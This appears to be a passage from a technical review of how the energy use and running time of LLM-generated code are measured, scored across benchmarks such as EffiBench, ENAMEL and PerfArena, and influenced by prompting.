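RAPL also counts the energy used by any other work on the machine during the test. Van Kempen and colleagues switched off every nonessential process. Other teams set loose limits on background load. Rua and colleagues' 60 percent limit would allow a fair amount of other work on a two-core machine, so their results depend more on using a machine reserved for testing.

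### Running time as a substitute for energy

If every program draws the same power, measuring energy adds nothing to measuring running time. Van Kempen and colleagues ran programs in many languages on one core, with the processor locked at its lowest clock speed, and measured a nearly constant 189.8 watts, with a spread of 0.5 watts.

Those conditions are unusual, though. The server had two large processors and only one slow core active, so it would probably have drawn most of the 190 watts anyway. A busy core at that speed may add only a few watts, so a half-watt spread could hide a noticeable difference in net energy.

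Rua and colleagues let the clock speed and the number of cores vary, as in ordinary use. The models' rankings by energy and by running time were very similar, with correlations of 0.91 on the LeetCode exercises and 0.97 on ten more demanding programs. The match was looser for individual problems, where the fastest solution also used the least energy in 64 percent of cases on the LeetCode exercises and 80 percent on the demanding programs.

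Much of the disagreement on the LeetCode exercises is probably noise. Up to 13 models solved each one, often with similar code, and when the best solutions are within the 3.7 percent margin, chance can decide which is fastest and which uses least energy. The models differed more on the demanding programs, which would explain why the two measures agreed more often there. The method also links running time and energy, because Rua and colleagues calculate the energy of one LeetCode call by multiplying its running time by the average power of the whole test process.

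Their power readings suggest that, on the test machine, timing is usually enough to tell which of two programs uses less energy if one takes at least a fifth less time. For 90 percent of the LeetCode solutions, power was between 13.1 and 16 watts. Even if the faster program drew 16 watts and the slower one 13.1, the faster one would use less energy as long as it took less than 82 percent of the time (13.1 / 16). Closer comparisons need an energy reading.

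The exceptions come mainly from using more cores. For all 13 models, the gap between the model's code and the best solutions on the demanding programs was smaller in energy than in running time, because the fastest program often kept both cores busy. Van Kempen and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale when multiplying two large matrices. Python's NumPy library, which uses many cores and vector instructions, was 84 times faster than a simple C++ program but used only 44 times less energy, so it must have drawn about 1.9 times the power. Measuring only time would have overstated the energy saving by nearly a factor of two.

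### Who pays for idle power

Whether spreading work over more cores saves energy can depend on the subtraction in step 5. Van Kempen and colleagues fitted a curve to their server's power:

Power = 31 × log₂(cores) + 246 watts

The fit is rough, explaining about 72 percent of the variation. It gives 246 watts for one core and 339 for eight. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds on one core and runs only 1.5 times faster on eight because its parts often wait for each other. It would use 2,460 joules on one core and about 2,260 on eight, so running it on eight cores would save energy.

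Suppose the idle server draws 180 watts, an invented figure. After subtracting the idle energy, the program uses 660 joules on one core and about 1,060 on eight, about 60 percent more. Van Kempen and colleagues' conclusion that running programs on more cores nearly always saves energy on their server therefore depends on counting idle power.

The net figure, which excludes idle energy, describes what the program adds if the server stays on with nothing else to do, because its idle power is then the same whichever version runs. If the server can switch off or take other work when the program ends, finishing early also saves idle energy, so the full figure is more accurate.

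The choice also makes results from different studies hard to compare. The human solutions that Emami and colleagues measured used about a quarter of a joule and took about 0.13 seconds, an average of roughly 2 watts. The times came from a profiler that slows programs down, so the true power was probably somewhat higher. At the 190 watts that van Kempen and colleagues recorded on a similar server, a 0.13-second run would use about 25 joules, a hundred times as much. A 5 percent reduction would then save over 1 joule per run instead of about 0.01, and the break-even point would fall by a factor of a hundred. On a server with all 64 cores busy, dividing the idle power equally would give about 3 watts per core, much closer to Emami and colleagues' figure.

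## Scoring efficiency together with correctness

An energy reading means little unless the program works, because a program that stops at once and returns a wrong answer uses almost no energy. Correctness scores alone can hide differences in efficiency. In *PerfArena*, the comparison of 13 models by Rua and colleagues, Grok 4.6 solved 98.4 percent of the LeetCode tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7 percent, but Grok's working programs took 1.61 times as long to run.

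Some fast programs are wrong on only a few inputs, so random tests can miss their errors. The Fermat test checks whether a number is prime with one quick calculation, but a few non-primes pass it. In *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored it against an expert's solution, with 1 meaning equally fast. On random numbers, the Fermat test scored 1.25 and a correct but slow method scored 0.91. On an expert's tests, which include non-primes that pass the Fermat test and numbers that take the slow method longest, the Fermat test scored 0 and the slow method 0.17.

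### From pass@1 to efficiency scores

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If half of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, its pass@3 on that problem is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875.

An efficiency score also needs a measurement, usually running time, and a standard to compare it with. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) uses the top-rated human solutions to its 1,000 LeetCode problems as the standard. Its main score is the generated program's running time divided by the human solution's, averaged over only the problems that the model solved. GPT-4 solved 50.8 percent of the problems, and its working programs took 3.12 times as long as the human ones on average.

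*EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) inverts the ratio, dividing the human solution's time by the program's. On each of 623 contest problems in six languages, a working program scores this ratio, up to a maximum of 1, and a failed program scores 0. The final score is the average over all problems. A program that takes twice as long as the human solution scores 0.5. The cap stops a few very fast programs from dominating the average, but it also means that a program faster than the human solution scores no higher than one that matches it.

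Mercury, a 2024 benchmark of 256 LeetCode problems, compares a program's running time with those of past submissions to the site instead of with a single human solution. A correct program scores between 0 and 1 depending on where its running time falls among them, and an incorrect program scores 0, so the overall score is a pass rate weighted by speed.

Qiu and colleagues built ENAMEL, a set of 142 problems with solutions by a human expert. Small tests check correctness, and three further levels of tests use larger and larger inputs. Each problem has a time limit T, set at twice the longest time that the expert's solution needs. On each level a program scores

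f = max(0, T − t) / (T − r)

where t is the program's time on the slowest test of that level and r is the expert's. Matching the expert gives 1, and reaching the limit gives 0. The three levels count for 3, 3 and 4 parts out of 10, and a wrong program scores 0 on the whole problem.

One of the problems asks for the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Its three levels test inputs up to n = 30, 9,000 and 10,000. A program that keeps recomputing earlier numbers passes the small tests but runs out of time on the first level. A program that computes each number once, in order, handles n = 30 but not the larger inputs, so it scores about 0.3. Only methods that skip ahead by doubling n score on all three levels.

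The average of these scores over all problems is eff@1. Its extension, eff@k, is the expected best score among k programs for each problem. Suppose a model writes three programs that score 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average, 0.43, estimates eff@1. The three possible pairs have best scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so the estimate of eff@2 is 0.7. Averaging over every pair gives a steadier estimate than drawing one pair at random.

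### The same two models under five scores

Suppose two models attempt ten problems, and the reference solution to each takes 1 second. Model A solves nine, and each of its programs takes 1.6 seconds. Model B solves six, and each of its programs takes 1.25 seconds. The running times of past human submissions are spread evenly from 1 to 3 seconds. To keep ENAMEL's score simple, each problem has a single level and a time limit of 2 seconds.

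| Score | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| EffiBench time ratio (lower is better) | 1.60 | 1.25 | B |
| EffiBench-X time score | 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 | A |
| Mercury | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.53 | A |
| ENAMEL eff@1 | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | B |

EffiBench-X, Mercury and ENAMEL all give failed programs zero, but they rank the two models differently because slow programs lose marks at different rates. A 1.6-second program keeps 63 percent of the marks in EffiBench-X and 40 percent in ENAMEL. Changing the time limit alone can also change the ranking. With a limit of 3 seconds instead of 2, model A would lead on eff@1 by 0.63 to 0.53, and the two would tie at a limit of 2.3 seconds. Qiu and colleagues found that the eff@1 of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, rose from 0.421 to 0.541 as they relaxed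 the limit from 1.5 to 3.5 times the expert's time.

Models can rank differently on correctness and efficiency. GPT-4 solved more of ENAMEL's problems than GPT-4 Turbo (83.1 percent against 79.6) but had a lower efficiency score, eff@1 (0.454 against 0.470). Qiu and colleagues suggest that simple methods are easier to get right but slower to run. On EffiBench-X, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, 79.4 percent, but had a time score of 47.8. Qwen3-32B solved 70.4 percent and had the best time score, 62.2.

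### Leaving failures out or charging for them

A score that covers only solved problems favors a model that solves only easy ones. If model A in the example instead takes 1.2 seconds on each of the six problems that B also solves and 2.4 seconds on each of three harder ones, its average is still 1.6 seconds. EffiBench's ratio still puts B ahead, even though A's programs are faster on those six problems.

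In EffiBench, the best time ratio among all 42 models, 2.59, belonged to StarCoder2-15B, which solved only seven problems (0.7 percent). Huang and colleagues point out that such models produce correct code only for simple problems, where it is easier to be efficient. When they compared seven commercial models on the 210 problems that all seven had solved, the ratios narrowed to between 3.05 and 3.27. The latest version of GPT-3.5 had looked clearly slower than GPT-4, at 3.40 against 3.12, but on the shared problems the two were nearly equal, at 3.07 and 3.06.

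Comparing speed only on problems that every model solved is fair, but it removed 790 of the 1,000 problems here, and adding models can only remove more. A problem stays only if even the weakest model solves it, so the hard problems, where the choice of method matters most, are the most likely to be dropped.

Scoring failures as zero keeps every problem in the comparison but combines incorrect and slow programs in one number. Qing and colleagues report that the most efficient model, Qwen3-32B, reaches about 62 percent of human efficiency. That average includes a zero for each of the 29.6 percent of problems it failed. Dividing 62.2 by the 70.4 percent it solved gives about 0.88 for its working programs. The same division gives 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-32B therefore loses most of its score to incorrect programs and Gemini to slow ones, which a developer would address in different ways.

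A scorer also needs a rule for programs that run past the time limit, since their full running time is unknown. One rule treats a stopped program as if it had finished exactly at the limit. If the limit is twice the expert's time, a program stuck in an endless loop then counts as half as fast as the expert. When Qiu and colleagues tried this rule in place of eff@1, two openly available models, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, moved ahead of GPT-4. Under eff@1, a stopped program scores 0 for that level however long it would have run.

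### One number or several

A combined score fixes an exchange rate between correctness and speed, and that rate suits only some users. For energy, the right rate depends on how often the program will run. If a developer keeps asking until one program works, its total energy is

total = g / p + runs × e

where g is the inference energy of one attempt, p is the pass rate and e is the execution energy per run. Dividing by p accounts for the failed attempts, on the assumption that every retry succeeds at the same rate.

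Suppose each attempt by model A or B uses 1,000 joules, and their programs use 1.6 and 1.25 joules per run, respectively. Producing a working program then takes an average of 1,111 joules with A and 1,667 with B. B's lower execution energy makes up the difference after about 1,600 runs. If a script runs once a night, A's version uses less total energy for more than four years, but if a web service calls a function ten times a second, B's version uses less within three minutes. The better choice therefore depends on how often the program will run, which a benchmark can't determine.

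Separate scores let users decide which measures matter most, but often there is no single winner. Rua and colleagues report pass@1, running time, energy and peak memory side by side, because programs face different limits on a phone, in a cloud service and in a small container. Readability and security need scores of their own. In training, however, the reward has to be a single number, so its designer has to decide how to weigh the measures against each other.

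### Whose program is the reference

An efficiency ratio depends on the reference solution, and human solutions vary a great deal. Qiu and colleagues took their problems from HumanEval, which includes human-written solutions, but had their expert design a better algorithm and then a faster implementation for each problem. Measured against the expert's solutions, HumanEval's own had an eff@1 of 0.455, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.454. Thirty-four of HumanEval's solutions ran out of time, and eleven gave wrong answers. If the team had kept HumanEval's solutions as the reference, GPT-4 would have looked about as efficient as a human programmer.

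Expert solutions take a lot of work, and each additional programming language adds more. Qing and colleagues collected human solutions from contest sites, and where a language had none, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to translate one without changing its method. They submitted the translations to the original sites where possible and kept only those that the sites accepted. Some of the "human" solutions are therefore model translations, which may differ from what an expert in that language would have written.

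For each task, Rua and colleagues use the best working program that any of the 13 models wrote as the reference, rather than a human solution. The collection behind their LeetCode problems had human solutions only in Python, and programmers had tuned many of the available solutions to the second problem set for particular processors, so they would not run unchanged on the test machine. The team keeps the reference programs fixed, so adding a new model does not change older ratios. These references are suitable for comparing models with one another, but they don't show how any model compares with a good programmer.

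### Thirteen models compared in pairs

PerfArena, whose measurements ended in November 2026, has two sets of problems. The first comes from LeetCode, where many problems are so light that every correct program takes about the same time, so Rua and colleagues chose problems whose correct solutions differ in running time. They started with 1,973 problems and the running times of past Python submissions. They dropped a problem if the typical submission ran for less than 10 milliseconds, or if fast and slow submissions were less than 10 milliseconds apart. They ranked the rest by the ratio of slow to fast running times and kept the top 33 at each of LeetCode's three difficulty levels. The second set has ten heavy programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection for comparing programming languages, including a simulation of the planets and a program that builds large numbers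 of trees.

Each model wrote one program per problem in each of seven languages (C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript), from the same prompt. On the LeetCode set, 8,720 of 9,009 programs were correct, and on the demanding set, 735 of 910 were, for a total of 9,455 correct programs.

Timing every program on every LeetCode test would have taken too long, so the team chose a smaller set. They recorded how each test loaded the processor, using counts of instructions, cache misses and similar events, and grouped tests that did so in similar ways. They kept one test from each group and the test that used the most energy, 501 in all, and weighted each by the number of tests it represented. In a check on 20 tasks, using the smaller set changed which of two programs ranked as faster in 1.5 percent of comparisons.

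To rank the models, Rua and colleagues compare them two at a time. Whenever two models have both solved the same problem in the same language, the program with the lower time, energy or memory wins, and a difference within the measurement noise counts as half a win for each. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives every language model a strength, such that

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

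If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, for example, A wins 60 percent of the time. The method fits the strengths to all the results, and a model's win probability is its average chance of beating each of the other twelve. Each pair is compared on every task that both models solved, so one weak model does not reduce the number of tasks used to compare the others. A failure does not lower a model's rank and is counted in pass@1 instead.

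In the table below, the win probabilities for time and energy are percentages, and 50 is average.

| Model | LeetCode: solved (%) | Time wins | Energy wins | Demanding set: solved (%) | Time wins | Energy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7 | 62 | 61 | 100.0 | 72 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 58 | 58 | 97.1 | 63 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 56 | 50 | 98.6 | 59 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.1 | 54 | 54 | 97.1 | 44 | 52 |
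| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0 | 53 | 52 | 97.1 | 65 | 63 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.1 | 53 | 52 | 31.4 | 61 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8 | 51 | 56 | 92.9 | 57 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 49 | 48 | 94.3 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 47 | 47 | 34.3 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1 | 46 | 45 | 74.3 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.4 | 43 | 45 | 64.3 | 39 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1 | 39 | 43 | 78.6 | 29 | 31 |
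| Grok 4.6 | 98.4 | 39 | 40 | 90.0 | 45 | 48 |

Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90 percent of the LeetCode tasks, so pass@1 hardly separates them. Its correlation was 0.59 with the time ranking and 0.40 with the energy ranking. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the demanding set, the correlation between pass@1 and the energy ranking was 0.73 and remained significant after correction. Pass rates may therefore be some guide to code efficiency when the problems are hard, but they are hardly any guide when the problems are ordinary exercises.

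The 3.6-fold gap in running time on the demanding set is weakly supported because it compares GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-6 Astra on only the 24 of 70 tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solved. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 52, and its programs took 2.76 times as long as Astra's. A gap of a little under three is the safer estimate.

The small demanding set weakens other comparisons as well. In Rua and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini ties for the lead in running time there despite a win probability of 31 percent, because 24 programs are too few to show that it is slower. They count one model as dominating another if it is significantly better on at least one of time, energy and memory and significantly worse on none. GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 of the other 12 models on the LeetCode set and 10 on the demanding one, and no model dominated it. No model dominated GLM-5.3 Flash on the demanding set either, but it had solved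 only 22 tasks.

Models usually ranked similarly in time and energy, with some exceptions. On the LeetCode set, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked seventh in time and third in energy. When models have similar times, modest differences in average power can change their order in energy. Peak memory did not distinguish any of the models on the LeetCode set, probably because the programming language's own software uses most of the memory.

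The best model also depends on the language. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest LeetCode programs in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest in the other five languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second in C++ and tenth in Python. Rankings in two different languages ordered about three quarters of the model pairs the same way. Shuffling the language labels raised this agreement to 86 percent, so the differences between languages are larger than chance would produce.

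On the LeetCode set, programs by GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest working program from any of the 13 models for the same task. No single model reliably wrote the fastest programs. Each contributed some of them, from 4.6 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 12 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

Rua and colleagues took one program per task from each model. Because 11 of the 13 models generated theirs with some randomness, repeating the experiment could change close rankings. They measured everything on one two-core processor, so a program that gains from many cores could rank differently on a server.

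### How model code compared with human code in 2025

*Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* is the main evidence from 2025 on how the energy use of generated code compares with that of human solutions. Islam, Jonnala and colleagues (2025) gave 878 EffiBench problems to 20 models and let each model try up to 25 times, showing it the errors from its last attempt. They kept the first program that passed all 100 tests, ran it five times, and measured processor and memory energy, minus idle energy.

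Human solutions used the least energy. Code from DeepSeek-V3, the most efficient model, used 1.17 times as much on average, and code from GPT-4o used 1.21 times as much. Code from Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro used more than twice as much as the human solutions. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the better models at writing correct programs. It solved 79.5 percent of problems on the first attempt and needed the fewest attempts per solved problem, so choosing a model by correctness would have favored one of the least efficient.

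A few programs used far more energy than average. On problems that call for dynamic programming (storing the answers to smaller subproblems for reuse), backtracking or operations on individual bits, Gemini 1.5 Pro's worst program used 449 times the energy of the human solution, compared with 149 times for Llama 3.3 70B and 46 times for GPT-4o. One such program can shift an average. If 299 programs matched the human solutions and one used 449 times the energy, the average ratio would be 2.5. A model that averages twice the energy of the human solutions may therefore write ordinary code for most problems and choose a very inefficient method for a few.

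The small gaps at the top are less certain. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 20 models solved 298 of the problems. On these, the human solutions ran for 74.16 milliseconds on average and DeepSeek-V3's programs for 75.64 milliseconds, only 2 percent longer. A 17 percent difference in energy is surprisingly large by comparison, and part of it may be measurement error because the runs are so short. None of the 20 models is among the 13 that PerfArena compares, so the ratios describe an earlier generation of models.

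### Whether the benchmarks can detect a faster program

Islam and colleagues used 878 EffiBench problems because they found the other 122 defective. Twelve lacked proper tests. In the other 110, the human solution crashed on the tests, either because the solution or the tests contained syntax errors or because the tests built trees and linked lists incorrectly. Broken tests can fail a good program, so results on the unrepaired set understate what models can do. When the human solution crashes, there is also no valid human running time to compare with.

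Tests can run correctly and still miss differences in speed. Le and colleagues collected 1,538 problems from EffiBench, ENAMEL, Mercury and EvalPerf, a benchmark of performance-heavy tasks. Each problem had an ordinary solution and one they took to be faster. They ran both 30 times on the original benchmark's tests, and the second was reliably faster for only 94 problems, or 6.1 percent.

That figure exaggerates the failure of the benchmarks, since most of the "faster" versions come from EffiBench, which supplied 1,000 of the problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote those versions, and Huang and colleagues had reported that its code was about three times slower than the human solutions, so no benchmark should be expected to show them running faster. The ENAMEL figure is also doubtful. Le and colleagues count 164 problems for it, and the longest list in the tests for one of them has six numbers. Qiu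 and colleagues kept only 142 problems when they built ENAMEL and designed large inputs to separate fast methods from slow ones, so the reruns probably did not use its full tests.

The remaining two benchmarks, Mercury and EvalPerf, together have 374 problems. The faster version reliably outperformed the slower one on 27, about 7 percent, so the criticism holds for these two benchmarks.

To find out why, two team members compared the code by hand for 308 of the problems that showed no difference. In 99 cases, the "faster" version was no real improvement. It renamed variables, reordered conditions or, in 15 cases, was identical to the ordinary solution. One Mercury example differed only in the order of its conditions, and Le and colleagues attribute its measured advantage to noise. The other 209 pairs differed in method or data structure, but the test inputs were too small for this to affect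 the results. In an EffiBench problem about finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter, no test string was longer than ten characters.

A poor choice of method is a leading cause of slow generated code, but small inputs can hide it, since a poor method adds almost no running time on a ten-letter string. Qing and colleagues attribute 37.1 percent of the inefficiencies in GPT-4o's programs to poor choice of method, and 28.0 percent of those in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

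Le and colleagues then had language models write tests meant to make inefficient code run longer, with further steps to diagnose and repair any that failed. The new tests revealed a faster version in 45 to 49 percent of the 209 pairs with a real difference. On the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably beat the ordinary solution on 150 of the 1,538 problems, GPT-4o mini on 96 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80. On one set of new tests, the counts rose to 680, 396 and 274. The models ranked in the same order, but the differences between them, which had looked trivial, became large.

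The new counts may overstate how well the models do. The test writers could see the ordinary solution and checked their tests against it, so some inputs may target its particular weaknesses, which would make almost any other method look better. A developer cares most about the inputs a program will receive in use, which may be neither ten letters long nor half a million.

PerfArena's problems pass this kind of check more easily because the team selected them for differences in speed. The slowest correct program took 2.1 times as long as the fastest on a typical LeetCode task and 4.3 times as long on a typical demanding task. Repeated runs of the same program varied by only 1.3 and 2.8 percent, respectively.

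### Familiar problems and shortcuts

LeetCode problems and the Benchmarks Game programs have been public for years, along with many of their fastest solutions. Rua and colleagues think they are almost certainly in the models' training data, so the scores may overstate how efficient a model's code would be on a new problem. Every model has this advantage, though not necessarily to the same degree.

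Qing and colleagues tried to avoid problems that models had already seen by favouring contest problems published after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. Models trained on later text may have seen those problems too. Qiu and colleagues avoided LeetCode, and their expert's solutions were new when they published them in 2024. Code Llama 34B scored 0.268 on their benchmark, ENAMEL, compared with 0.336 on EffiBench and 0.424 on Mercury, which they attribute partly to models having already seen LeetCode solutions. But the three benchmarks use different scores and different problems, and models A and B show that the choice of score alone can produce gaps of that size.

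Shortcuts are harder to judge, because some of them are good engineering. Among PerfArena's demanding programs, Claude Opus 5.5's Python simulation of the planets compiles C code and calls it, and ran 64 times faster than the next-fastest Python program. Four other programs, three by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and one by GPT-5.5, were supposed to build many trees and count their parts. They calculated the counts with a formula without building any trees, and ran 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built them.

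Rua and colleagues left these five programs out of the rankings and the reference set but still counted them as correct in pass@1. That is reasonable for a comparison of how well models write Python. However, a user who only wants the planets' final positions could use the C code, as long as the machine has a compiler. Someone who needs the tree counts could likewise use the formula, though it is useless for testing how fast a language allocates memory. It is impossible to tell from the output alone which of these uses a task was written for, so the prompt should specify any methods the benchmark allows or forbids.

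To find shortcuts, the team reviewed by hand any program that ran at least twice as fast as the median of the other solutions to its task. This rule caught only 13 of the 31 LeetCode programs that cached results between calls. Most of the Java and C# solutions to one problem cached results this way, so the median was fast too.

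## Asking for efficient code in the prompt

The simplest way to get efficient code from a model is to ask for it. The developer adds a few words to the request and needs no test runs, measurements or training. The added words change the model's scores for possible next tokens. In the pair-sum example at temperature 1, with scores of 2 for the lookup table and 1 for the loop, the model wrote the table program 73 percent of the time. If a request for low energy use raises the table's score to 4, the model writes the table program 95 percent of the time, and the average energy per run falls from 0.27 joules to 0.055, a saving of 80 percent.

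The energy saved by asking for efficient code depends on how often the model already writes it. A model that writes the table program 99 percent of the time without being asked averages 0.018 joules per run, and no wording can save more than 0.01 joules of that. A model that has never learned the table method will rarely write it with any prompt.

### What developers add to a request

Rekhi and colleagues tried 21 prompts, most of which combine several of these additions:

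| Addition | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Plain request | A sentence asking for energy-efficient code |
| Definition | An explanation that efficient code keeps running time, memory use and processor cycles low |
| Expert role | An instruction to act as an expert competitive programmer, or a senior engineer with ten years' experience |
| Guidelines | General advice, such as avoiding unnecessary data structures, and tips on a language's fast libraries |
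| Paired examples | Solved problems, each with an efficient and an inefficient program |
| Step-by-step reasoning | An instruction to work through the problem before writing the code |
| Second turn | A follow-up message asking the model to optimise the program it has just written |

A second turn gives the model a complete program to work on, whereas the other additions have to influence the program as the model writes it.

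### Code Llama on a Raspberry Pi

Cursaru and colleagues ran one of the first tests of whether asking a model for energy-efficient code saves energy. They gave the smallest version of Code Llama, with 7 billion parameters, three problems: Two Sum, the pair-sum problem; Closest Numbers, which asks for the pairs in a list with the smallest difference; and String Replacement, which swaps one piece of text for another throughout a large file. The model solved each problem in C++, JavaScript and Python, at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. For each combination, it wrote one program from a plain description and one with the added sentence "Make the code as energy-efficient as possible", for a total of 54 programs.

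The team ran each program 30 times on a Raspberry Pi, along with a human solution to each problem in each language, while an external meter took 5,000 readings a second. They chose demanding inputs. The Two Sum list had 100,000 numbers with the matching pair at the end, the Closest Numbers list had 39,000, and the text file had 268 million characters. The table shows the average energy per run over the three temperatures, in the units Cursaru and colleagues published.

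| Problem | Language | Human solution | Plain prompt | Energy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest Numbers | C++ | 0.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| | JavaScript | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| | Python | 0.4 | 230 | 233 |
| Two Sum | C++ | 0.4 | 37.6 | 0.2 |
| | JavaScript | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| | Python | 0.7 | 389 | 434 |
| String Replacement | C++ | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| | JavaScript | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| | Python | 11.9 | 12.7 | 24.9 |

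The added sentence clearly helped in one case out of nine, Two Sum in C++. In six others, it changed energy use by 12 percent or less. In the remaining two, it increased energy use, multiplying it by about 2.5 for Closest Numbers in JavaScript and doubling it for String Replacement in Python.

Two Sum in Python shows how little it helped to ask for efficient code. Code Llama's programs used more than 500 times as much energy as the human solution, which uses a lookup table. A list of 100,000 numbers contains 5 billion pairs, so the model had almost certainly written a program that checks every pair, and it seems to have done so again when asked to save energy.

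Cursaru and colleagues give their figures in millijoules, but the unit is probably milliwatt-hours, which are 3,600 times larger. The averages, each multiplied by its 30 runs, add up to about 129,000, and collecting the data took 36 hours. That implies an average power of a few watts if the unit is milliwatt-hours, which is about right for a Raspberry Pi, but only about a thousandth of a watt if it is millijoules. The ratios between programs are the same in either unit.

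The success in C++ is doubtful too. A program does the same work each time it gets the same input, yet two of the plain-prompt C++ programs for Two Sum had lowest readings of 0.13 and typical readings of about 41.5. The runs that used about 1/300 of the usual energy probably stopped early. The programs from the energy prompt had typical readings of about 0.1, less than a third of the human solution's energy. These programs may contain very good lookup tables, or they may have failed as soon as they started.

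Correctness tests would settle the question, but Cursaru and colleagues describe none, and Masthan Ali and colleagues do not list the experiment among the studies that measured functional correctness. Cursaru and colleagues also caution that this single improvement could be accidental.

Another weakness is that the team generated only one program for each combination of problem, language, temperature and prompt, then ran it 30 times. The statistics therefore measure how much one program's energy use varies between runs, not how much Code Llama's answers vary between requests. For Closest Numbers in JavaScript, the test put the probability of seeing such a difference between prompts by chance at less than one in 10,000 trillion, but that calculation accounts only for measurement noise. Each prompt had only three programs, one per temperature, and another request might have produced a program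 with quite different energy use. To test the effect of the sentence, the team could have generated 30 programs with each prompt and counted each program as one observation.

The same limitation affects their finding that temperature has almost no effect. They found a significant difference between temperatures in only one of nine comparisons, for String Replacement in Python. But temperature controls how much a model's programs vary between requests, and one program at each setting isn't enough to measure that variation. The variation matters most when a developer generates many programs and keeps the best.

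### Why the same instruction can help or hurt

Cappendijk, de Reus and Oprescu (2024), in *An exploration of prompting LLMs to generate energy-efficient code*, read the generated programs to find out where the energy savings came from. They gave three LeetCode problems to five models: three 70-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama and two 33-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek Coder. Besides a plain request for an energy-optimised solution, they tried prompts to use library functions and to use for-loops instead of while-loops, both of which earlier research had linked to lower energy use in Python.

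The plain request changed energy use by more than 5 percent in only 2 of 14 cases with a usable result, lowering it by 17.3 percent in one and raising it by 13.4 percent in the other. Smaller changes mean little, because the energy measured for identical programs on a laptop differed by up to 4.9 percent, and some of those differences were statistically significant.

The tip about loops had much larger effects, which came from whether the programs used Python's built-in sort rather than from the loops themselves. On a sorting problem, the tip led one version of Code Llama to write a program that used 59.7 percent less energy. The new program still had a while-loop, but it replaced the model's own sorting code with the built-in sort, which runs as compiled machine code. The same tip made one DeepSeek Coder program use 465.5 percent more energy. The original joined two lists and called the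 built-in sort, while the new version merged them by hand in Python with three while-loops.

The 17.3 percent saving came from a better method for finding the median of two lists. The model searched for the middle position directly instead of merging and sorting the lists. Prompts can therefore change both the method and the library calls, but the result may have little to do with what the developer asked for.

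### Small models, and the verdict on early studies

A prompt that worked on small models would be especially useful because these models use little energy for inference. In *Toward Green Code*, Ashraf, Danish and colleagues (2025) had four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters revise top-rated human solutions to 150 LeetCode problems. They tested four prompts, which assigned a senior-engineer role, made a plain request, showed examples of optimised code, or supplied a plan for improvement. GPT-5, a much larger model, wrote the plans, so the results for that prompt do not depend only on the small models' own abilities.

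The best combination, Qwen2.5-Coder with a plan, used 1.7112 milliwatt-hours per program, compared with 1.7122 for the human solutions. Ashraf and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the saving is only 0.06 percent, and the readings are implausible. The programs ran for about 6 milliseconds, so 1.71 milliwatt-hours (6.2 joules) implies a power draw of about 1,000 watts on a virtual machine with eight processors. Nearly all of the reading must have come from something other than the program, perhaps the measuring tool's start-up. The experiment therefore can't show whether prompting small models saves energy.

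Masthan Ali and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, 12 of which used some form of prompt engineering, and found no prompting strategy that worked consistently across models, tasks, languages and machines. One study found an average energy reduction of about 18 percent, but it was not statistically significant. In another, asking again cut one program's energy use from 18.3 joules to 1.0, but requests for efficiency did not help consistently across the eight models tested. *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (2025), which compared prompts on three machines, also reported limited effects overall.

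Weak methods may explain part of these mixed results. Only 13 of the 18 studies fully checked that the code worked before comparing energy, and only six fully described their generation settings. Some tested just three to six problems, too few to separate the effect of a prompt from random variation between answers.

### Twenty-one prompts and ten models

Rekhi and colleagues, whose study is not among the 18, ran a much larger test. They compared their 21 prompts with EffiBench's standard prompt, which asks the model to act as a code developer and shows it one solved problem. They first screened all 21 on 110 Python problems with three models (Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax M3 and Granite-4.0-H-Small), and used the 59 problems that all three models solved with every prompt.

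The eight best prompts cut energy use by 34 to 49 percent. None of them was a bare request, a request with a definition, or a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer.

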